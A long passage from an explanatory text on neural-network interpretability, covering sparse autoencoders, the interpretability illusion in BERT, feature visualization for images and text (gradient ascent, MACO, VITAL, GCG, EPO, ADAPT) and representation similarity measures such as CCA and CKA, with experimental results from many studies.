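The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large activations of the latents, which pushes most of them to 0. The researcher sets λ to balance the two. Other versions fix how many latents may be active.

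The pentagon from the first section shows how a sparse autoencoder can separate features that share units. There, two units held five features, and one feature at strength 1 gave a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. An autoencoder with five latents can read along all five directions and subtract 0.31 from each reading. The latent for the feature that is present then activates at 0.69, the other latents give 0, and **W**₂ scales the result back up. In practice, Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many latents as the layer has units, or 73,728 for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

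Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, so its latents have no predefined meanings, and there are far too many to study by hand. Researchers therefore collect the examples that activate each latent most and have a language model describe them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable. The neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

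The descriptions can still be narrow. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that a latent's top examples are often nearly identical, which leads the describing model to focus on their literal wording instead of a broader concept. The paper therefore also gives the model the words that the latent makes more or less likely, and allows "uninterpretable" as an answer.

Published descriptions often rest on less evidence. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) selected latents as informative about the quality of summaries, then looked up their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such descriptions. One small language model had written all the descriptions from top-activating examples. Many were about numbers or code, and only a few had anything to do with evaluating a text. Either the descriptions or the way the paper selected the latents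 could be at fault.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested whether a neuron's top examples suggest the same meaning in different collections of text. They used 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 passages from a random sample of Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from novels. They ran each text through BERT and recorded the final layer's representation of a marker at the start, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence.

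The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. A researcher with only this dataset might conclude that the neuron responds to song titles. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of bags and pockets, such as a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each list had a clear pattern, but the three patterns had nothing obvious in common.

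To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top examples for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, some contained the top examples for one of 33 random directions, and 29 contained randomly selected sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. The table gives the results as percentages.

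| Ten sentences with | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest activations of a neuron | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| The highest scores along a random direction | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Nothing in common by design | 14 | 38 | 48 |

The patterns among top examples were real, since annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences. But they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so finding a pattern is no evidence that training gave a neuron a special role.

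Bau and colleagues had found the opposite in AlexNet. When they replaced the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer with random combinations of them, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The layers probably explain part of the difference, because AlexNet applies its non-linear function to each unit separately and BERT's final layer has no such step at its output. The tests also differed, since Bau and colleagues counted matches with fixed labels, while the annotators could accept any pattern they noticed.

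Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes of the illusion. One is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its representation with high accuracy, so the datasets occupy different regions of representation space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region may not resemble those furthest along it in another.

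Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the pattern within each list, which the differences between the datasets don't explain, to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a direction may come from the same cluster, and would then share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. The researchers call such a topic a local concept. A global concept becomes more common as one moves along a direction from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept does so only within one dataset's region.

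They tested this by comparing the distances between the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences come from one cluster, the two sets of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. This difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence that the datasets differ.

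The last cause is people's tendency to see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6. Unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others made up 48% of all top examples, but the illusion persisted without them.

BERT may still have global concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of the combinations, which is still far more than chance would produce. But top examples are a poor way to find such concepts. If a direction combines ten of them, its ten top sentences might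 each show a different one and appear to have no pattern.

### Do sparse autoencoders escape the illusion?

A latent that stands for a single concept should mean the same thing in any text. But the choice of data matters even before anyone looks at examples, because a sparse autoencoder also learns its latents from text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied the direction that represents refusing a request in a small chat model. Sparse autoencoders trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents, while one trained on chat data did better.

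Sparse autoencoders are probably most likely to miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on them. Three designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Even training on the same data doesn't always give the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, and just 30% of them appeared again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that more data makes the latents more reproducible, although reconstruction quality levels off much sooner. A latent's name may therefore describe one useful way of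 dividing up the activations, and another training run might divide them differently.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, come closest to repeating the BERT experiment with latents. They scored descriptions of latents from two language models on general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. For each scoring method, they calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents, which would be 100% if the choice of text made no difference. For detection, the most stable method, it was 15% in one model and 41% in the other.

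Some of this variation is legitimate, since a latent that responds to code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the ten latents with the best simulation scores on one collection of web text overlapped with the top ten on a similar collection less than random selections would. Drawing new examples from the same collection also reshuffled the top ten for most scoring methods. Average scores barely changed, so a researcher who reports only averages would miss the problem. The experiment compares scores instead of meanings, so it does not show how many latents would get a completely different name, as neuron 221 did.

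In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, the descriptions got similar fuzzing scores for both. Scores fell close to chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that repeated words no longer had the same input.

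Random layers preserve differences between words, which also helped the probes on untrained networks. A latent can therefore respond only to "Tuesday", and be easy to describe, even though the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained network from the random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained network this spread grew in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents, while the random networks' latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder itself at or near random values, and its latents still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. As with the random directions in BERT, a clear pattern does not show that the network learned it.

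Some scores may also be poor measures of description quality. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that in stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, examples that activated a latent had 1.9 marked tokens on average, while those that didn't had 3.6. Given the number of marks in the inactive examples, a rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time without using any description, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. The models don't seem to have used this shortcut, but the rule shows that a high score on these tests doesn't require a good description.

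Chen then tested descriptions on ordinary text that offered no such clues. The scorer's predicted activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331 with the right description and at 0.013 with another latent's description. The descriptions therefore contain information about their latents but leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

### Looking below the top

The inputs that excite a unit most are only a small part of what it responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. They took four examples from one group, added a text that did not activate the latent, and asked people to find the intruder. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Weak activations were harder to interpret but still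 had recognisable patterns.

In another version, all five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. When this intruder was the weakest example and the other four were among the strongest, a language model identified it 51% of the time. The intruder would be impossible to find if every latent only detected whether one concept was present, so for many latents the texts change with the strength of the activation.

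*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature in an image network that responded moderately to green surfaces and white lines, as on a tennis court, and most strongly to a tennis ball. Someone who looked only at the images that activated it most would call it a ball detector and miss its response to the court.

Different concepts can also occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in a Llama model that had average activations for news stories about computer chips. Stories with higher activations included business topics such as subscription plans, and those with lower activations included sport and world news. To test whether the ranges matter, the researchers erased a concept by changing a neuron only when its activation was in that concept's range.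 This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron, which is better evidence for the ranges than the examples alone.

A single description can't cover a unit that responds to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled as possibly having one meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and words such as "a" before a noun. Across the GPT-2 XL neurons tested, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for descriptions borrowed from other neurons. The average over all five was only 0.65, compared with 0.52 for borrowed descriptions, so some of the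 additional meanings are probably weak or wrong.

Low activations would also have helped in the invented example. In the small set, the second unit's activation is 0 for the street without grass and 1 for the street with a grass verge. Neither image contains a horse, so the difference points to grass, even though the top two images suggest horses. If the set lacked the street with a verge, every image with grass would also show a horse, and we would have to find or construct a new image to tell the two explanations apart.

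## When is it better to build an input than to search for one?

Feature synthesis, also called feature visualization, constructs an input that strongly activates a unit instead of searching a dataset for one. It can therefore separate two things that always occur together in the dataset. Researchers also use it on directions and the latents of sparse autoencoders.

### Gradient ascent on an image

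Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its inputs. Feature synthesis keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe the basic procedure, which dates from 2009. It starts from random noise, calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation *f*(*x*), and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

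*x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

The number η sets the size of each step. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps. They reach an image that no small change would improve, so another starting image may lead to a different result.

In the invented example, suppose we describe an image by two numbers between 0 and 1, the amount of horse and the amount of grass, and the grass unit's activation is three times the amount of grass. The gradient is then (0, 3). If we start at (0.1, 0.1) and set η to 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to the grass and nothing to the horse. After three steps the image is at (0.1, 1), and the unit's activation is 3. A slight penalty on anything that doesn't raise the activation would remove the remaining horse. We end up with a meadow, although the small set contains no meadow and its top two images both show horses.

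The same procedure works for a concept vector **v**. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built images whose activations **h** align as closely as possible with **v**, by maximising **h** · **v** / ‖**h**‖. The images were largely the same for classifier and segmentation vectors, even though the segmentation vectors had done better on images with new backgrounds. Two vectors can therefore produce similar images even when a numerical test shows a difference between them.

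### Why the raw result looks like noise

In a real network, gradient ascent on the pixels usually produces an image that looks like television static. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that the gradient tends to be large for patterns that change sharply from pixel to pixel, whereas photographs mostly change gradually. Networks are sensitive to fine patterns that people barely notice. Adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them, exploit this sensitivity. The static does excite the unit, but we learn little from it about how the unit responds to photographs.

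One remedy is to penalise unnatural images. *SALVE* (2025), which constructs images for sparse-autoencoder latents, combines the activation with two penalties:

*f*(*x*) − α‖*x*‖² − β TV(*x*)

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts. *SALVE* also applies random transformations to the image before each step, which removes patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

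Another remedy is to describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the waves instead of the pixels, which suppresses fine noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a stricter method, MACO, which keeps the strength of every wave fixed and changes only its phase, meaning where its crests fall. The strengths come from natural images, so the result has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail.

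A single image may also show only one of the things that excite a unit. An image built for the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, for example, might show only a cat. Researchers therefore often build several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them.

Generative models can make the images much more realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which turns text into pictures, and searches for a text prompt whose picture strongly activates the chosen units. But a generator can add details of its own and can't show patterns it is unable to draw. *Diffexplainer* (2024) criticises an earlier method because its generator kept producing bees for the "bee" class, which could conceal other patterns that also raise the bee score.

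*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that hand-designed penalties can also introduce outside biases. The raw, noisy image is the only one in which every detail is there because it raised the activation. Each remedy makes the image easier to read but adds details that may be there for another reason.

### Bringing the dataset back

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect real reference images, such as the image patches that most excite a unit, and record how strongly each channel in several earlier layers responds to them. They then adjust the constructed image until its activations have a similar distribution, instead of trying to maximise a unit's activation. This discourages the repeated eyes or petals that fill many synthetic images, because a real photograph rarely excites a channel in so many places at once.

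The comparison used images that each method constructed for ResNet50's classes. The table shows how often ResNet50 and a separate model, CLIP, assigned the images to the intended class. The Fourier method is the basic version that adjusts waves, and DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations.

| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 (%) | Recognised by CLIP (%) |
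|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 |

The Fourier method and MACO have low scores in the first column even though they maximised the score of the intended class. Their images apparently also contained features that raised other classes' scores even more. In a study, 58 people described the images in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's images came closest to the true class.

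But the reference images make the method depend on a dataset again. In the invented example, using images A and B as references would put a horse back into the synthesized image. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. Grass behind a bird may excite many channels, but it gets little weight if those channels don't contribute to a beak detector. In our example, this weighting would remove the horse, because horse features don't contribute to the grass unit. The weighting would not reveal a pattern missing from all the references.

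### Do people learn more from constructed images?

Constructed images are useful for interpretation only if they help people predict what a unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images or the photographs that activated the channel most and least. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

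In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. With photographs they were more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 65% of the time with a single synthetic reference and 73% with a single photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Using channels that looked especially easy to interpret didn't make a significant difference.

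This test may favour photographs, because the reference photographs and the test images come from the same dataset. Someone who mistakes a grass detector for a horse detector will still choose correctly if nearly every grassy picture shows a horse. Synthetic images are supposed to be better at separating such features, so a fair test has to separate them too.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that does this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a different square covered. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. If the channel detects grass and the photograph shows a horse on grass, covering the horse should reduce the activation less than covering the grass, so anyone who mistook the channel for a horse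 detector would choose the wrong copy.

The experiment included 323 online participants and two of the researchers, who knew the task well. Online participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Without references, they were right 60% of the time. The two researchers did only slightly better than the online participants. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gave the right answer 63% of the time. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs, in a test that should have suited them. The covered squares were all the same size, so they may often have hidden only part of the feature or more than one, which would make any advantage harder to detect.

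In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the original comparison to nine image networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network. They worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary version, which fits the explanation of why raw synthesis produces noise, but photographs were still far more helpful.

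In two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Both kinds of reference show what happens at the extreme but don't give people a good idea of a unit's ordinary behaviour.

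These studies used versions of the standard 2017 synthesis method, so images from newer methods might do better. In Görgün and colleagues' study, people rated VITAL's images as closer than MACO's to the photographs that excite a unit. This comparison between two synthetic methods doesn't test whether VITAL's images would help people more than the photographs themselves.

### Do networks process constructed images differently?

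Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. A constructed image may excite a unit through a different route than photographs do, in which case we can learn little from it about the unit's normal role.

They first showed this is possible by building a deceptive circuit into InceptionV1. One part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit then passes on the activation of a feather-responsive unit for photographs and of a doughnut-responsive unit for synthetic images. Feature synthesis on the circuit's final unit therefore produces doughnuts, although that unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Adding such circuits for every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

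With a different technique, Geirhos and colleagues made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same synthetic image, without changing the network's accuracy. They added filters that stay inactive for photographs and turn on only at the much higher activations that synthesis reaches. Someone who wanted to hide what a network does could therefore fool an inspector who relied on synthetic images.

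Ordinary networks don't contain deliberate traps, so the researchers also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They constructed an image for each class and compared its activations in each layer with those of photographs from the same class. On their scale, 1 means the constructed image and the photographs are as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the early and middle layers, the activations for a cat photograph were no more similar to those for a synthetic cat than to those for a pizza photograph.

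Synthetic and real cats can differ somewhat in the early layers without harm, because an image can show a cat in unusual colours or textures. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts such as ears and paws, so the synthetic cats should have resembled real ones there. The check covers only one network, one synthesis method and the units of the last layer, so it is good evidence against that method but weaker evidence about others.

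Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's extremes is not enough to predict the rest of its behaviour. If we know which inputs give the highest and lowest activations, *f*ₘₐₓ and *f*ₘᵢₙ, we can predict the midpoint for every other input and never be wrong by more than (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes and very different values in between. We can't even be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much more predictable, but we can't establish that from the synthetic image alone.

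In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a network that predicts brain activity to build images for different areas of the brain. The images for successive visual areas showed increasingly large and complex patterns, as neuroscientists would expect. But for an area that responds to faces, the network predicted about four times as much activity from the built images as from a photograph of a real face. Such images can correctly suggest what kind of thing a region responds to without resembling anything it normally receives.

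Later work answers part of the objection, though it doesn't affect the proof about extremes. *CoSy* (2024) compared photographs with pictures from a generative model for 50 classes and found that the activations of the class units overlapped strongly. This supports using generated pictures to test units, but it isn't evidence for images made by gradient ascent. VITAL's images come closer to passing the check because they are built to match the activations of real images in several layers. In a late layer, its images for five breeds of dog fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while the Fourier method's images all fell at nearly the same point, away from any photograph.

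Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too. Sometimes the two agree, as in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), where the synthetic images and the top dataset examples for one latent in an image generator both showed human figures. But the generator produces a picture in many steps, and at one of the three steps where the researchers studied this latent, synthesis produced only plain images.

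*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines the two approaches more closely. It shows real images that strongly activate a feature alongside reconstructions with the feature turned down or up. In the invented example, we could turn down the grass feature in the image of the horse in tall grass. If the grass fades and the horse stays, we can tell the two explanations apart from the image alone.

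### Searching for text token by token

Text is harder to construct than an image because tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. For example, no token is a small step from "cat" towards "dog". The usual solution is to replace one token at a time.

The most common method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It represents each token as a list with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the activation. GCG tries a selection of the replacements with the highest estimates, keeps the text that gives the highest activation, and repeats.

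The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) examined the estimates for sparse-autoencoder latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among the replacements GCG tried, those with better estimates were only slightly more likely to raise the activation, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gains. The search also gets stuck easily. Runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset.

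A simpler alternative, BEAST, extends a text with likely next tokens from the language model, keeps the partial texts that activate the latent most, and repeats. It needs no gradients, but it can only add tokens at the end, so it can't change earlier ones.

### Activation against fluency

GCG often produces strings of word fragments and punctuation from several languages. Evolutionary prompt optimisation, or EPO, therefore also rewards fluency, meaning how predictable a text is to the language model. For a text *t* with *n* tokens, it maximises

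*L*_λ(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − (λ/*n*) Σ [−log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)]

Here *f*(*t*) is the latent's activation and *p* is the probability that the language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The sum divided by *n* is the average cross-entropy, which is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. λ sets the weight on fluency.

Suppose a gibberish text has an activation of 20 and a cross-entropy of 10, and a fluent text has an activation of 15 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0.5, the gibberish scores higher (15 to 13), but with λ = 1, the fluent text does (11 to 10). EPO runs the search with several values of λ at once and returns a range of texts, from fluent ones with weaker activations to less readable ones with stronger activations.

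In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. They chose latents that differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. They checked separately that people's ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy.

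The table shows how often each method produced a higher activation than the latent's top examples from a large collection of text. Graham and colleagues developed the two variants of EPO. In one, the language model GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidate texts, and in the other, a second model fills in new words around the tokens that activate the latent most.

| Method | Beats the top dataset examples (% of latents) |
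|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the examples and a description | 17.3 |
| GCG | 68.8 |
| EPO | 95.1 |
| EPO with rewriting by GPT-4o | 94.9 |
| EPO with filled-in words | 96.9 |

Constructed texts also corrected some interpretations based on too narrow a set of examples. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but texts from EPO's variants that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent responded mainly to the number 1, although its published description suggested otherwise. The gradient-based methods found this, but GPT-4o, which had been given the description, wrote texts that missed it.

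### ADAPT and the price of a run

Cardoso and colleagues developed ADAPT because they found that GCG and BEAST often fail on different latents from each other. ADAPT starts with several independent searches like BEAST's, but it can also insert tokens in the middle of a text. It then improves the results by alternating at random between GCG's replacements and replacements to which the language model assigns high probability. It keeps the best texts from each search separately so that the final texts aren't all variations of the same phrase.

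ADAPT was tested on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each constructed text's activation was divided by the highest activation among the latent's stored dataset examples, and the text was also ranked among the top 15 examples. A ratio above 1 means that the text activates the latent more than any of those examples. ADAPT's average ratio matched or exceeded the other methods' in every layer. It produced a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the latents, than EPO for 78.6%, and than BEAST for 84.0%. It didn't match the dataset's top examples for every latent, so a weak result may mean only that the search failed.

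GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in this test, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since ContextBench excluded texts that were not fluent and Cardoso and colleagues compared only activations. They also gave GCG six independent attempts, while EPO searched for similar texts of varying fluency.

Fluency is worth this effort only if it makes the texts easier to interpret. Three people rated constructed texts for 60 latents from 1 (no recognisable pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change its ratings, while ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher. GCG texts with higher activations also tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645), so a strange text can still contain a clear clue. But the raters had already seen an explanation of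 the latent and its top examples, which makes a pattern much easier to recognise than it would be for an unknown latent.

Optimised texts raise the same concern as synthetic images. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to construct texts that have nearly the same effect on a model's output as ordinary sentences. These texts contained more rare tokens, and linear probes could distinguish them from the ordinary sentences using only a few of the model's activations. But switching off those activations generally had a similar effect on both kinds of text. So the models represent optimised text differently, but the experiment doesn't establish that they process it with a separate mechanism. It also didn't test texts built to activate a single latent.

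Each ADAPT run took about 80 seconds on one NVIDIA A40 data-centre processor. At that rate, covering the roughly 16,000 latents of a single layer would take about 15 days. A dataset search can record the activations of all these latents in a single pass through the text, so a survey takes much less computing time that way.

Building an input makes more sense for a few latents whose top examples are ambiguous, or for a target that no existing search has covered. For example, Cardoso and colleagues looked for text that activates two latents at once, one for Marvel superhero films and one for magnets. ADAPT produced text containing "Stark magnet", which combines the name of the superhero Tony Stark with the topic of magnets.

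## What does it mean for two networks to represent things alike?

Every method so far examines one network at a time. Researchers also want to know whether two networks have learned the same things, for example when they share a design but started from different random weights, or when one processes images and the other text. A representation similarity measure takes the activations of both networks for the same inputs and scores how alike the two representations are.

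### Why we can't match units one by one

The order of a network's units is arbitrary. If we swap two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network behaves exactly as before. So comparing the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other, and so on, is not a reliable way to tell whether the two networks represent things alike.

Matching each unit to its closest counterpart doesn't solve the problem, because one network may spread over several units what another stores in one. As with word embeddings, we can also rotate a layer's activations without changing the output if the next layer's weights reverse the rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that the same holds for any invertible linear map, which may also stretch some directions more than others. They also cite earlier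 work that searched two networks for interchangeable groups of units and found only very small ones in the intermediate layers.

Most similarity measures therefore compare how the two networks arrange the inputs, regardless of how individual units respond. They differ in which changes to the arrangement they ignore.

### Four ways to compare two arrangements

In the formulas below, **X** has one row for each of the *n* inputs and one column for each unit of one network, and **Y** is the same for the other network. We first subtract each unit's average activation from its column.

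Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each representation such that the inputs' scores along the two directions are as strongly correlated as possible. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the previous ones, and so on. If ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the correlations and the smaller layer has *p* units, a common summary is

CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / *p*

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, it measures the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs, then compares the two networks' lists of distances. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) sets out a version that scores similarity by the rank correlation of the lists, so the score depends only on the order of the distances in each list.

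Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses dot products instead of distances:

CKA = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ · ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

Here ‖**M**‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix **M**. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. You get the same number if you take each pair of inputs, multiply their dot product in one network by their dot product in the other, and add up the results.

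The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores distances altogether. For each input *i*, it finds the *k* closest other inputs in each network, *N*ₖ(*i*) and *N*′ₖ(*i*), and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

neighbour score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ₖ(*i*) ∩ *N*′ₖ(*i*)| / *k*

The Procrustes distance, an older measure, rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances between corresponding points.

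| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | The best-correlated directions | Any invertible linear map, including stretching some directions more than others |
| RSA | The order of the distances | Rotation, overall scale, and anything else that keeps the distances in the same order |
| CKA | Dot products between inputs | Rotation and overall scale |
| Neighbour score | Which inputs are closest | Any change that leaves each input's *k* nearest neighbours the same |
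| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation, and overall scale if both sets are first scaled to the same size |

These differences can greatly change the score. Suppose two networks both have the horse and grass units from the invented example, but one multiplies the grass activations by ten and the other the horse activations. Each unit in one network is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other, so CCA is 1. But CKA on the full set is 0.04, because the images differ almost entirely in grass activation in one network and almost entirely in horse activation in the other.

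Now compare a network that has only the horse unit with one that has only the grass unit. With one unit each, CKA is simply the squared correlation between the two units. On the small set, the activations minus their averages are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5), which gives

CKA = 4² / (4 × 5) = 0.80

On the full set, it is 1² / (6 × 9.5) = 0.02. The networks look alike on the small set only because the images with horses also have more grass. The full set includes the empty meadow, which the grass network can't distinguish from the horse in tall grass, while the horse network places the two as far apart as possible.

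### When a measure ignores too much

The next layer can undo any invertible linear map, which is a reason for a similarity measure to ignore such maps. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all of them generally can't tell layers apart when they have at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose there are three images and a layer has three units. Unless the three lists of activations are linearly dependent, some invertible map moves the images to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), wherever they were before. The measure must therefore give the same score to every layer without such a dependence. Using more inputs than units would avoid this, but it isn't always practical, because some layers of image networks have more units than there are images in the training set.

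They add that the scale of a direction isn't arbitrary. Networks tend to learn first from the directions along which their inputs vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar main directions. CCA discards the scale of each direction.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers of the same design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. CCA did no better than guessing, picking the right layer 10.6% of the time, or 1.4% if they averaged the correlations instead of their squares. In Transformers, the design behind most current language models, all the measures, including CCA, did reasonably well.

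CKA also showed that, in a network eight times deeper than usual, more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. Probes confirmed that these layers contributed little, since probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### Do the scores track behaviour?

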